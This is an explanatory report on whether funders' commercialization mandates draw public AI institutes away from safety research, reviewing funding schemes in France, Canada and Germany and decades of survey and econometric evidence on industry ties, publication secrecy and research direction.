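# Do commercialization mandates pull academic AI labs away from safety research?

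## What a commercialization mandate is and how it could displace safety research

A commercialization mandate is a funder's requirement that a research body produce commercial results, such as company partnerships, start-ups, licences or outside income. Governments often attach one when they fund a public AI institute, meaning an AI research body that depends largely on government money and is part of, or tied to, universities or a national science agency. France included a mandate in the 2018 call for its AI institutes. Canada's national institutes have targets for industry partners and non-federal revenue, according to the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) by ISED, the federal industry department.

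Such institutes also employ people who could study how AI systems fail and whom they harm. Observers disagree about whether a mandate draws them away from that work, because a company contract can take up a safety researcher's time or pay for one the lab could not otherwise afford. Critics point to tobacco and soft drinks, where company-backed research tended to favor the companies. Defenders answer that aircraft and train makers need AI they can trust and pay academics to work on it.

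Universities matter here partly because outsiders expect them to be neutral. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with specialists in AI safety and ethics, includes a policy manager at a non-profit who funds student fellowships for this reason. The study also reports worries about the influence of commercially driven research.

No study appears to have measured how a commercialization mandate affects a lab's safety research. Most of the evidence concerns industry ties, a much broader category that includes any link between an academic and a company, including funding, consulting, joint appointments, co-authorship, and company-supplied data, computing or models. Academics form many of these ties by choice, whereas a mandate makes them a condition of public funding.

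### Where an academic AI lab gets its money

Most labs rely on a mixture of core funding, project grants and company contracts. A lab may spend core funding on research it chooses. Project grants pay for a defined piece of work and are usually awarded through a competition. Company contracts pay for work a company wants, and often specify who owns the results and when the lab may publish them.

Fraunhofer, Germany's large applied-research organisation, works in AI and many other fields. According to Fraunhofer's *Finances*, core funding makes up no more than a third of its budget, and its institutes must win the rest. In 2025, industry supplied 31.0% of the operating budget for contract research, and project grants from the German federal and state governments supplied another 30.1%. Fraunhofer says the resulting "pressure to acquire contracts" is a strength because it encourages enterprise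 and keeps researchers close to what the economy and society need.

A commercialization mandate can make company income a condition of public funding. It usually does this through a matching requirement, a rule that public money must be accompanied by a set amount or share from other sources. For example, the French research agency ANR's call *Instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle* (2018) required applicants to have company commitments worth at least 20% of the budget when they applied, with a target of 33% after three years. At least a third of the full budget was to come from public partners such as universities, at least a third from companies, and at most a third from new state money. The state would pay part of its share as a capped top-up after the companies had contributed. Each institute also had to set an ambitious numerical target for creating start-ups.

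If companies must supply at least a third of an institute's budget, they have a good deal of influence, because the budget cannot exceed three times what they pay. An institute that receives €5 million from companies can have a budget of up to €15 million. If one partner withdraws €1 million, that ceiling drops to €12 million.

France later moved to nine "AI clusters", four of which had been institutes under the 2018 scheme, and set a 20% minimum for private co-funding. The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that most clusters far exceeded this minimum. ANITI, the cluster in Toulouse, was at exactly 20%. Its directors, Gratton and Redon (2024), presented a planned budget of €90 million. The largest item was €30 million from industry, which they marked as a target, as they did the €10 million from the region.

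Governments can also reserve money for safety research, which means that a lab may spend it only on that. A government may fund both commercialization and safety at once. Canada's June 2026 strategy set aside $130 million for commercializing AI research and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to Swensrude (2026), *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*.

### What counts as safety research

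Safety research is work meant to find, understand or reduce harm from AI systems. In interpretability, researchers trace how a model's internal computations lead to its answers. In red-teaming, they attack a model, for instance with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, and record what works. Safety research also includes evaluation, which means testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, failures or harmful behaviour. Daws (2026) reports in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* that New York gave a new centre at Binghamton, a public university, the job of independently testing the most advanced systems.

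According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, shrank from 17.6% to 0.6%. The paper links these changes to the spread of chat models, so the shift is poor evidence of commercial pressure. It still matters for arguments about mandates because some of these subjects are far easier to sell than others. A firm with a chatbot can use better safeguards immediately, but it is hard to think of one that would commission work on agent foundations.

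### How a mandate could reduce safety work

A commercialization mandate could displace safety research most directly through the budget. Where labs receive more state money if they bring in company income, a project with a paying partner is worth more to the lab than an equally good project without one, and many safety questions have no obvious customer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that the easiest and most profitable AI gets built first by default, and that government should help safety technologies arrive sooner. A mandate risks steering public money back towards what the market would have funded anyway. Core funding gives researchers more freedom. Interviewees in ISED's evaluation said that five years of stable, flexible funding let researchers change direction quickly, and the evaluation gives AI safety as its example.

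Partnerships also take time. Somebody has to find the company, agree the contract, attend the meetings and build the prototype. In *The effect of publicly co-funded industry-science collaboration on scientific production*, Huenermund, Lopes-Bento and Pellens (2026) study competitive programmes that encourage academics to develop innovations with firms, and note that these programmes require more of scientists' time. A safety researcher who spends one day a week on partnerships has one less day for safety research, even if the lab still lists the job as a full-time safety post.

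A mandate could also displace safety research more slowly, through hiring and promotion. Honest scientists vary in their topics and methods, and a company can choose those whose work already suits it, then leave them alone. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. The chosen scientists have more money and data, publish more, and rise to posts where they judge other people's work. In the paper's example from heart medicine, drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs were safe, and those scientists often became prominent. An AI lab under a mandate might strengthen the effect by counting contracts and start-ups when it promotes staff, though this is conjecture.

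The evidence on publication is firmer. In *Delay and secrecy*, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole used a survey of 1,060 German academics in many fields. Among those with industry sponsors, 41% reported a partial or complete ban on publishing some of their research, compared with 7% of those with other outside sponsors. The survey was about sponsorship, not mandates or AI safety. But secrecy would be especially harmful in safety work, because other users of a system would not learn of a fault that a contract keeps confidential, and young researchers who need publications would have a reason to pick another subject.

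Testing a partner's product is also awkward. Companies' terms of use already block some academic tests, such as those of AI in job and police interviews, according to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "safe harbours", which would protect researchers from legal action and account suspension if they test responsibly, and asks companies to promise not to retaliate over critical findings. These risks exist with or without a mandate, but a matching requirement increases the potential loss. Even if nobody makes a threat, a director can see that a lab that embarrasses a partner could lose both the contract and the state money it brought in.

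### How a mandate could increase it

Companies can pay for safety researchers whom the public budget would never have covered. In Quebec, four aerospace firms and two public funders put $6.7 million into DEEL, a project on certifiable AI for aircraft and other critical systems that ran from 2020 to 2025. The project led to more than 67 publications and 24 doctorates, according to *DEEL*, an account from IID, Laval University's data institute. Some of the work, such as predictive maintenance, counts as safety research only under a broad definition, but the work on making aeronautical classification systems interpretable clearly qualifies. A second phase, planned for 2026 to 2031, has four themes, including robustness, interpretability and reliability.

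Firms also fund safety research when no mandate is involved. Mace AI (2026) is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and safety, and its chief scientist values university research because others can inspect and verify the methods. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that the chipmaker promised British AI safety research $50 million of computing a year for five years. Both examples show that companies will pay for safety research, but they are little evidence of what happens when a government requires a lab to find such companies.

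Access to companies' models and data may be worth more to academics than funding. Companies hold the models and the records of how people use them, and an academic without an industry partner often has to use the public version. *Studying People to Study AI* stresses industry's large-scale deployment data and skilled researchers, and one participant argued that companies doing risky research should be "more academic". Bak-Coleman and colleagues think existing safeguards are inadequate, but even they reject a complete separation between academia and industry, because collaboration can give academics data they could not otherwise obtain and carries their findings into products and policies.

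Some customers also want safety itself, or at least the certification that depends on it. ANITI is the strongest example because it operates under a real co-funding requirement. Its partners include Airbus, Alstom and Renault, and its programme centres on trustworthy AI, with six industrial chairs for which it expects substantial funding from companies. An aircraft maker has little use for software that a regulator will not approve, so it has reason to pay for evidence that a model stays within safe limits. In Science|Business' *France has committed €360 million to nine AI clusters*, the director of another French cluster says trustworthy AI is a top priority for industrial as well as academic partners.

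These are largely the institutes' own descriptions, and making vision software reliable for aircraft is quite different from testing a general-purpose chatbot for dangerous abilities. Still, they show that some paying customers do want safety work. Defenders of mandates also argue that a finance ministry might refuse to fund an institute at all unless companies shared the cost. In that case, the lab would not exist without the mandate, so any safety research it does is a gain.

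The effect on safety research therefore depends largely on whether company projects add to a lab's existing work or replace it, and on whether the safety questions that customers pay for are the ones the public most needs answered.

### Displacement, dilution and redirection

An invented lab makes the possible outcomes easier to tell apart. It has 100 researchers, and 10 of them work on safety.

Suppose a mandate leads the lab to add 30 applied posts to its existing 100. Safety's share of researchers falls from 10% to 7.7%, because 10 of 130 now work on it. This is dilution, a fall in safety's share because other work was added while the amount of safety work stayed the same. Now suppose the lab instead hires nobody and moves three of its 10 safety researchers to company contracts. If all 10 would have stayed on safety without the mandate, the lab has lost three posts' worth of safety work.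 This is displacement, which means that the lab does less safety research than it would have done without the mandate.

| Change in the invented lab | Safety researchers | All researchers | Safety's share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10% | Starting point |
| 30 applied posts added | 10 | 130 | 7.7% | Dilution |
| Three safety researchers moved to contracts | 7 | 100 | 7% | Displacement |
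| Four safety researchers switched to a partner's safety problem | 10 | 100 | 10% | Redirection within safety |

The shares alone, 7.7% and 7%, hardly distinguish a lab that lost no safety work from one that lost almost a third of it. Raw numbers can also mislead. If the lab still has 10 safety researchers but would have grown to 15 without the mandate, the mandate has displaced five.

In the table's last row, four people stop testing chatbots for harmful behaviour and start making a partner's inspection software more robust, so the number of people working on safety stays the same. This redirection within safety moves researchers from questions companies do not want studied to ones they find useful. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in companies' own research, which focuses more on aligning and testing models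 before release than on problems such as bias once people are using them.

Academic research on social media offers a parallel. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that about half had industry ties. These ties were unusually common in research on users who share misinformation and sparse in research on the dynamics of the platforms. The pattern is consistent with redirection, but the paper does not claim that company money caused it.

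### Self-selection

Self-selection complicates nearly all of this evidence, because researchers who take industry money may have differed from their colleagues beforehand. For example, a computer scientist who enjoys practical engineering and has never cared much for safety questions might sign a company contract and go on publishing nothing about safety. Comparing her with a colleague who has no contract and many safety papers would seem to show that industry money drives out safety research, even though the contract didn't change her research.

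Czarnitzki and colleagues raise the same problem about secrecy, noting that academics who care less about disclosure, or do more applied work, may be more willing to accept a sponsor's restrictions. Ideally, they write, researchers would assign industry sponsorship to academics at random and observe the effect on disclosure. Random assignment would spread the engineers and the safety enthusiasts evenly between the sponsored and unsponsored groups, so any later difference could reasonably be attributed to the sponsorship.

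Whole labs also select themselves into mandates. The 2018 French call accepted only applicants that already had companies willing to pay, so the winners were probably closer to industry than other labs before the mandate began. Comparing them with labs that have no mandate helps only if the two groups had similar research topics and company links beforehand. Selection can also make mandates look better for safety than they are. An aircraft maker that needs certifiable software will go to a lab that is already good at it, and observers may then credit the contract with safety research that the lab would have done anyway.

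## University patenting becomes policy and the first surveys of secrecy, 1980 to 2005

In the United States, much of the debate about commercial pressure on academics goes back to 1980, when Congress changed who owned inventions made with federal research money. Until then, the agency that paid for the research had normally owned the patents and could license them to companies, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The Bayh-Dole Act allowed universities, other non-profit institutions and small businesses to own them instead. A university could now patent a discovery its biologists made on a federal grant, license it to a drug company and collect royalties.

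According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bayh-Dole Act*, the law was meant to use patent ownership to encourage companies to develop federally funded inventions. A company that must spend years testing a drug wants some assurance that a rival can't copy it, and an exclusive licence provides that.

Supporters thought the old system wasted public research. Companies had turned fewer than 5% of government-owned patents into products, according to the University of Minnesota's *Changing the Rules of Discovery*. *Comments to NIST on Rights to Federally Funded Inventions* (2021), by the American think tank ITIF, credits the Act with an almost immediate rise in academic patenting. The 100 leading research universities received 177 patents in 1974, 408 in 1984 and 1,486 in 1994, the public policy scholar Richard Florida reported in *The Role of the University*, published in Issues in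 Science and Technology. But other policies changed too. In 1981 Congress extended tax breaks for industrial research to work that companies supported at universities, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up programmes that tied federal support to industry participation.

Newberg and Dunn (2002), in *Keeping Secrets in the Campus Lab*, describe critics who regard companies' commercial aims as fundamentally incompatible with academic values. Cohen, Florida and Randazzese (1996), in *For Knowledge and Profit*, summarise a more precise version of this worry from the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David. Academic science rewards whoever publishes a discovery first, so others can soon build on the results, whereas companies profit from keeping results to themselves. If the two mix, scientists may publish less and move towards applied problems, which would slow the growth of the basic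 knowledge that later technology depends on. Nathan Rosenberg and Richard Nelson were more optimistic because work on practical problems had often raised new basic questions.

Bayh-Dole let universities commercialize their research and gave them a financial motive to do so. It was weaker than the commercialization mandates now attached to some AI institutes because it did not make research money conditional on finding corporate partners. The NSF programmes were closer to these mandates.

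### Secrecy in the life sciences

David Blumenthal of Harvard and his colleagues surveyed academics and companies in the life sciences, where university research was often close to a saleable product. In their 1984 survey, researchers with company funding were more productive than their peers, both academically and commercially. According to Cohen and colleagues, the pattern still held ten years later for researchers with modest company funding, but those who depended on it for a large share of their support were less productive on both counts.

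In the 1994 company survey, 82% of firms that funded academic life-science research said they sometimes required researchers to keep information confidential to allow time to file a patent application. That restriction is fairly limited, since the findings can be published once the application is filed. More troublingly, 47% said they had occasionally required secrecy for longer than filing took. 58% typically asked for more than six months of secrecy, although guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, allowed 30 to 60 days.

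The academics' own answers were milder. Blumenthal (1997) concluded that withholding results was not widespread among life scientists, but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial of them. Of the 410 scientists who reported holding back results, 28% (about 115) did so to delay the publication of undesired results, according to Krimsky (2018). This is probably the survey's most relevant figure, because in safety research an undesired result may be the finding that a product fails or harms someone. Companies weren't necessarily behind the delays, since a scientist may also be slow to publish evidence against a favourite theory.

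In one well-known case, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper drugs worked as well as Synthroid, which dominated a $600 million market for thyroid treatment. Synthroid's maker, which had sponsored the study, stopped publication after a leading journal had accepted the paper, as Florida recounted in Issues in Science and Technology.

The evidence on choice of topic was weaker. Blumenthal's group found that company-supported biotechnology research tended to be short-term, and Dianne Rahm and Robert Morgan found a small association between working with industry and doing more applied research. Yet basic research made up 77% of American academic research in the early 1970s and about 66% from 1980 to the late 1990s, so most of the fall came before Bayh-Dole. These figures give little support to the idea that university patenting caused a general retreat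 from basic science, though a national average could easily hide changes in a field as small as safety research.

Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues asked scientists whether other academics had refused to share with them. They surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 universities that received the most NIH money in 1998. Among geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind published findings, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). The figure counts scientists, not requests, so it includes anyone who made 30 requests and was refused once. Even so, a single refusal can prevent a scientist from checking an important result.

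HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* describes a survey led by Blumenthal of more than 1,800 life scientists, in which 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists said they had withheld data. Those who had were more likely to have relationships with industry beyond research funding, though geneticists also had plenty of non-commercial reasons to withhold data, including competition with rival labs. A ban on secrecy clauses in research contracts would not stop a scientist from withholding data to benefit a company she advises or partly owns.

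Secrecy also affected people at the start of their careers. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences, found that 23.0% had asked for material behind published research and failed to get it. Only 7.9% admitted to refusing such a request themselves. One scientist can refuse many people, which may explain part of the gap, but people are probably also more likely to remember being refused than refusing someone else.

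### Research centres with a commercial mission

The closest early parallel to a public AI institute is the university-industry research centre, a campus research body funded partly by companies. In 1994, Wesley Cohen, Richard Florida and Richard Goe reported on a national survey of these centres, and *For Knowledge and Profit* later covered the same data at greater length. They counted only centres with a 1990 budget of at least $100,000 and any amount of company funding. They estimated that 1,056 centres qualified, and the directors of 511 completed the questionnaire.

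Government supplied about 60% of these centres' money and industry about 20%. Many centres worked under something like a mandate to seek company support, since a government requirement was at least a somewhat important reason for doing so at 42% of them. But almost three-quarters of directors said the main push for the relationship with industry had come from academics or university administrators, and only 10.7% said it had come from companies.

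According to the centre directors surveyed, participating companies could delay publication at 52.5% of centres, require information to be deleted from papers at more than a third, and do both at 31.1%. At 21.3% of centres, staff could not always discuss a project with colleagues elsewhere in the university, and at 13.4% restrictions on discussion applied even among academics within the centre.

Centres that rated improving industry's products or processes as "very important" were more than twice as likely to allow deletions as those that rated it unimportant, and over 50% more likely to allow delays. Half of the centres that got most of their support from industry allowed deletions, compared with 30% of the others. A commercial mission may attract companies that want secrecy, so the mission did not necessarily cause the rules. Still, a funder that requires an institute to serve industry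 is asking for the kind of centre where these rules were most common.

Companies also influenced the centres' research agendas, and nearly two-thirds of directors described that influence as moderate or strong. Centres devoted 41.0% of their research effort to basic research, compared with 65.4% for universities as a whole. Many centres apparently started with applied work rather than shifting to it from basic research. Of those founded before 1985, 55.6% reported no change in their mix of basic and applied work, while 29.8% had become more applied and 14.6% more basic. Nationally, the share of basic research held steady as the number of centres grew.

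Cohen and colleagues found that centres that allowed deletions produced more prototypes and new products but fewer papers and doctorates, even after they controlled for some other differences between centres. Biotechnology was an exception to this trade-off, because a discovery there could be both good science and a commercial product. Some safety research may be similar, since a method that makes a model harder to attack can be published and also interest customers.

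Centres with the highest-ranked academics were the least likely to let companies delete information, yet companies still preferred to fund them. Cohen and colleagues attribute these centres' bargaining power largely to public research grants, which let the best researchers turn down terms they dislike. Public money also supported work that companies would not have paid for. About 80% of the centres that expected to survive without government funding said they would do less basic research. If the same pattern holds in AI, a mandate will put the most pressure on weaker labs and labs with little core funding.

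Nearly all the corporate research managers the team interviewed worried that closer ties with industry were drawing universities away from long-range science, which their firms relied on and could not easily replace. Several preferred small contracts with individual professors to membership of a large centre, where they had less control. A government that pushes academics towards commercial work may therefore push them further than companies want.

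### Berkeley's agreement with Novartis

The fiercest argument of the period was over a deal that no government had required. In April 1998 the University of California, Berkeley, launched an auction to find a corporate partner in plant genomics, according to the business-school case study *Novartis* (Eaton, 2004). The Swiss company Novartis won and agreed to pay $25 million over five years. Berkeley kept the patents and the royalties, but Novartis got the first chance to license 30% to 40% of the discoveries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotlight*. The deal was unusual because it covered the whole department of plant and microbial biology. California Healthline's *NOVARTIS* reports that protesters from the Biotic Baking Brigade interrupted the signing.

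Novartis also offered access to its research resources, much as AI companies can offer academics models and data. La Porte, a Berkeley political scientist, used the title of his paper, *Diluting Public Patrimony or Inventive Response to Increasing Knowledge Asymmetries*, to ask whether the university was giving away a public asset or had found a sensible way to keep up with companies that knew things academics did not.

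One of the critics' fears resembled the present question about AI safety. In May 2000 a California state senate committee held a hearing on such partnerships, and the Daily Bruin (2000), a student newspaper, reported concern about them because public universities had traditionally done independent risk assessment. If the biologists best able to study the risks of engineered crops all worked in a department that a crop company funded, the public might have no neutral experts to consult.

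Publication was another worry, since Novartis could review the work of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers before it was published. Berkeley had agreed to this without consulting them, and many were angry. But Kreeger reports in *University Bargains with Students' Rights* that three years into the deal, many students said the company had neither interfered with publication nor slowed their work.

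Lawrence Busch, a sociologist at Michigan State University, led a group of ten people who reviewed the agreement and reported in 2004. They found that neither the worst fears nor the greatest hopes had come true, according to a news report that GMWatch reposted as *Berkeley-Novartis deal gets thumbs down from peer reviewers* (2004). The *San Francisco Chronicle*, quoted by IPBiz (2004), said the review found no harm done but advised against such deals in future. The reviewers called the agreement an intriguing experiment and saw little reason to repeat it.

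The reviewers were more critical of how Berkeley had treated Ignacio Chapela, an outspoken opponent of the deal who was denied tenure in late 2003. They took no position on whether he deserved tenure, but they had "little doubt" that the relationship with Novartis had played a part in the decision, and they pointed to a potential conflict of interest among administrators. The deal also affected people who took none of its research money. The department's college received an unusual share of the overhead payments, and *Institutional and/versus Commercial Media Coverage* (Rudy et al., 2006) reports that some academics and students elsewhere in the college feared that their peers would see them as compromised.

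Berkeley was also a famous university with other sources of money, and Cohen and colleagues would expect academics at such a university to resist company pressure. A less secure department might have fared worse. Reviewers can also check whether a company blocked a paper far more easily than they can find a risk study that nobody dared to start.

### How far the surveys apply to AI

Policies that let companies delay papers are a poor guide to how often companies do so. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in its *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education* that 92.4% of 171 institutions had policies letting sponsors delay publication in some circumstances. Only 8.8% of 160 institutions reported knowing of a sponsor that had delayed publication of unclassified research beyond the policy's time limits in the previous three years. Central administrators may not hear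 of every delay, and the 8.8% figure excludes long delays within the limits.

Survey answers also depend on who is asked. Rahm surveyed more than 1,000 academics and technology managers (the staff who handle inventions and company agreements) at the 100 universities that did the most research. Among the managers, 79% said firms had asked for findings to be delayed or kept from publication, compared with 53% of the academics. Both groups may have been accurate, because a manager sees many more contracts than an academic does.

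Self-selection could explain part of the link between industry ties and secrecy in these surveys, but Czarnitzki and colleagues later found that industry sponsorship still restricted disclosure after accounting for self-selection.

Most of the evidence on individual scientists also comes from biology, where a single patent can protect a valuable drug and delaying publication for a few months can protect that patent. Patents matter less in AI, where companies can keep their models and user data secret without them. The survey of research centres is more relevant to AI because more than a quarter of the centres worked on software, but their directors were describing conditions in 1990. An AI company today may not need to delay an academic's paper if it can deny her access to the model she would have to test.

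## Studies that separate the effect of industry ties from researchers' own choices, 2006 to 2023

In a survey that Blumenthal's group published in 1986, 30% of life scientists with industry funding had considered commercial potential when choosing projects, compared with 7% of those without it. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2006) pointed out in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction* that this gap could reflect self-selection rather than the effect of the funding.

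From the mid-2000s, economists tried to tell these explanations apart with better data and statistical methods. They studied patents, sponsorship, joint grants and funding cuts, mostly in biology and engineering. None of the studies measured safety research, and only some of these topics resemble a commercialization mandate.

### Patents and publications in the life sciences

Azoulay and colleagues took a random sample of people with doctorates in the sciences behind biotechnology. They used records from 1968 to 1999 to follow the 3,862 who worked at American universities or public research institutes. Of these, 473 were inventors on at least one patent.

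Scientists who patented published more than their colleagues at every stage of their careers, so a simple comparison would overstate any benefit of patenting to publication. Comparing each scientist with her own earlier record makes the years after a patent application look worse than they were, because scientists tended to apply just after an unusually productive year.

The team therefore used inverse probability weighting. They estimated each scientist's chance of patenting in a given year from her recent and past publications, her earlier work with companies, her university and how closely her research resembled that of scientists with patents. They then gave extra weight to scientists whose decision to patent or not was unlikely given these factors. For example, a prolific biochemist who never patents gets extra weight because she shows how a scientist very similar to those who patent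 does without one.

In an invented example, 100 prolific scientists each publish five papers a year and 100 others each publish one. Patenting has no effect on anyone's output, but the prolific scientists patent more often.

| Scientists | Number | Chance of making that choice | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, patent | 40 | 40% | 2.5 | 100 |
| Prolific, no patent | 60 | 60% | 1.67 | 100 |
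| Others, patent | 10 | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| Others, no patent | 90 | 90% | 1.11 | 100 |

Before weighting, the patenters average 4.2 papers a year and the non-patenters 2.6, although patenting has no effect on how many papers they publish. After weighting, prolific scientists make up half of each group, and both groups average three papers a year.

Real scientists make this choice every year, so the team multiplied the yearly probabilities together. In its basic form, a scientist's weight in year *t* is:

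weight = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)

Each *p* is the estimated chance that she would do what she actually did that year. If she had a 90% chance of not patenting in the first year and a 20% chance of patenting in the second, and did both, her weight is 1 / (0.9 × 0.2), or about 5.6. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted the formula to keep a few scientists with very large weights from dominating the results. They also corrected for scientists who left academia, since the least productive were more likely to leave.

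Scientists published about 48% more after their first patent than comparable scientists without one, or 26.5% more with weighting. Comparing scientists with their own earlier records showed a 21.5% increase, and the team thought the true effect probably lay between these last two figures. Quality did not fall either. Patenters were about as likely as before to be first or last author, the positions that carry the most credit in biology, and their papers appeared in journals with slightly higher citation rates.

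Research topics did shift somewhat. Azoulay and colleagues scored each paper's "patentability" by comparing the words in its title with those that patenting scientists used. After a scientist's first patent, this score rose by 8.8%. Scientists also published in journals with slightly more company authors, and the share of their papers with an industry co-author rose by 29.4%. The average share was 7.5%, so the increase was about two papers in every hundred.

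These numbers fit the view that industry work adds to a scientist's other research better than the view that it replaces it. Suppose a scientist would have written 100 papers if she didn't patent, seven or eight of them with industry co-authors. If she patents and writes 126 instead, with just under 10% co-authored with industry, her papers without industry co-authors rise from about 92 to about 114. This calculation is rough, because a scientist can turn to commercial topics without a company co-author. But it shows how a lab's work could become more commercial while its other research also grew.

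Weighting can correct only for differences that researchers can measure. If scientists with more ambition or better business contacts both patented and published more, some of the apparent effect of patenting would be due to those traits. The team tested how strong such hidden differences would have to be to erase the increase in publications, and concluded that the increase would remain even with substantial hidden differences. They were more worried about effects on other people, such as a patent blocking a rival's research or a patenter steering her students towards jobs in companies.

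This evidence applies fairly loosely to AI safety. A scientist seeks a patent for a discovery she has already made, whereas a mandate may require a lab to find a company before it has discovered anything. The likely reasons for the extra publications apply better. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that patents bring academics into contact with companies, which can offer new ideas, money and equipment. AI companies have all three, and their equipment includes computing power that few universities can afford.

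### Novelty and confirmation in plant biology

Publication counts are a poor measure of the kinds of questions scientists ask. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studied those questions among researchers working on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small mustard relative that plant biologists use as a standard test organism. He combined fieldwork and archives with data on every article that mentioned the plant, according to AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science*.

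Evans argued that companies are largely indifferent to theory. Academics gain recognition by refining theories they share with colleagues, while a company may willingly pay for work on a gene that nobody has studied. He therefore expected industry ties to make academic work more exploratory and government funding to make it more confirmatory. He found strong support for the first prediction and more modest support for the second.

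"Governments reward replication; companies enable novelty," Evans said in *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010), a University of Chicago press release. He saw their roles as largely complementary, but warned that if government support kept shrinking, science could lose theoretical depth and the patient checking of results.

A company with an unusual problem might lead academics to a kind of AI failure they had never considered. But AI safety evaluation also needs a lot of confirmatory work. If one team finds that a model gives dangerous advice, others have to repeat the test with different wording and on later versions to learn how general the problem is. Commercial partners are unlikely to be interested in repeating tests.

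Plant biology is an imperfect guide to AI because AI companies do far more of their field's basic research than companies in plant biology do. Scientists who like novelty may also be more inclined to work with companies.

### Publication bans among German academics

Czarnitzki and colleagues also had to deal with self-selection in their German survey, which found publication bans far more common among academics with industry sponsors. In the 2008 online survey, academics reported whether outside funding had led to a complete ban on publishing some research, a partial ban or a contractual delay. Outside funding went to 856 of them, including 341 who had some from industry. Half of the industry-funded group reported at least one restriction, compared with about 15% of those whose outside funding came only from other sources.

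The chance that an academic reported delay or secrecy also rose with industry's share of her outside funding. For an average academic, a share ten percentage points higher meant a chance of 29.7% rather than 25.3%.

This estimate already includes one correction for self-selection. Czarnitzki and colleagues jointly modelled which researchers obtained outside funding and which of them then faced restrictions. They used age and gender to help predict funding, assuming that neither directly affected secrecy. The correction reduced the statistical estimate for industry funding by 18%, but the link between industry funding and restrictions remained strong. It accounted for who received any outside funding, but not for who chose a company over a public funder.

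To account for that second choice, the team looked for an instrumental variable, something that pushes academics towards industry money but has no other connection with secrecy. They used academics' ratings of how transparent the referees had been in judging their applications for European Union research grants. Someone who found the process opaque might turn to companies instead, without being any more secretive by nature. The team used gender as a second instrument.

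Industry funding still increased secrecy in this test, but the estimate was very imprecise. The analysis could include only 542 academics, and the instruments predicted industry funding rather weakly, scoring 5.3 on a measure where economists often look for at least 10. Czarnitzki and colleagues do not claim to have proved that sponsorship causes secrecy, but their evidence is considerably better than a raw comparison.

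The survey also offers one of the few comparisons between researchers who work under something close to a commercialization mandate and researchers who don't. Fraunhofer's institutes must raise most of their budget from outside, while the Max Planck Society concentrates on basic research. Based on the published percentages, about 30 of the 44 Fraunhofer researchers with outside funding reported a partial or complete ban, compared with about four of 63 at Max Planck and roughly 17% of university academics.

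Fraunhofer researchers were still more likely to report restrictions after the team accounted for industry's share of their funding, but the difference disappeared in the instrumental-variables test. Forty-four people is a small sample, and Fraunhofer does more applied work, which companies might want to protect wherever it was done. Group leaders and academics with more publications reported fewer restrictions, which is consistent with the American survey of research centres.

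Engineers are probably a better guide to AI than life scientists, and they reported far more secrecy. About half of the engineers with outside funding had experienced a partial or complete ban, compared with about 12% of life scientists. This gap was no longer statistically significant once the team allowed for funding and self-selection, so much of it may reflect the kind of funding engineers receive.

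Industry funding does not reduce every kind of openness. Czarnitzki and colleagues cite a study of biomedical researchers by Walsh and others, which found no relationship between industry funding and willingness to share research materials. In AI, for example, a contract may leave an academic free to share her own code but forbid her to publish a company's test results, which may matter more for safety research.

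### British engineers and the amount of industry work

Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and Lawson (2015), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Industry Collaboration*, asked how much industry work academics can do before it reduces their publications. They collected records for all academics in the engineering departments of 40 major British universities between 1986 and 2007. They measured industry work as the share of each academic's grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the field's main public funder, that included a company as a partner.

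These grants are closer to a mandate than patents are, because they combine public money with company participation, but the academics still chose whether to apply.

Banal-Estañol and colleagues found that publications first rose with the share of industry projects and then fell. The first few partnerships can give an academic practical problems to work on, money for doctoral students and a chance to test a theory. Later ones tend to offer weaker ideas and require more time for meetings and coordination. An academic who works mainly with companies may also end up providing routine services or face more restrictions on what she can publish.

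Self-selection could produce the same curve, because talented academics attract better companies, and those who care most about publishing may choose to do only a moderate amount of industry work. The team still found the rise and fall after comparing academics with themselves over time, using instrumental variables and allowing for the effect of past publications on future ones.

The choice of company matters as well. In an earlier study, Banal-Estañol and others found that joint projects produced more publications than purely academic ones only when the industrial partners were highly productive. A lab that must find a partner before a deadline may have to accept whichever company is available.

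Newer evidence supports the favourable findings. *The Double-Edged Sword of Industry Ties* (2025) reports a survey of 11,992 scientists, in which those who worked with partners outside academia tended to produce more papers among the 10% most cited. The link was stronger for joint research than for work done at a partner's request. But this is an association, and companies may have approached scientists who were already doing influential work.

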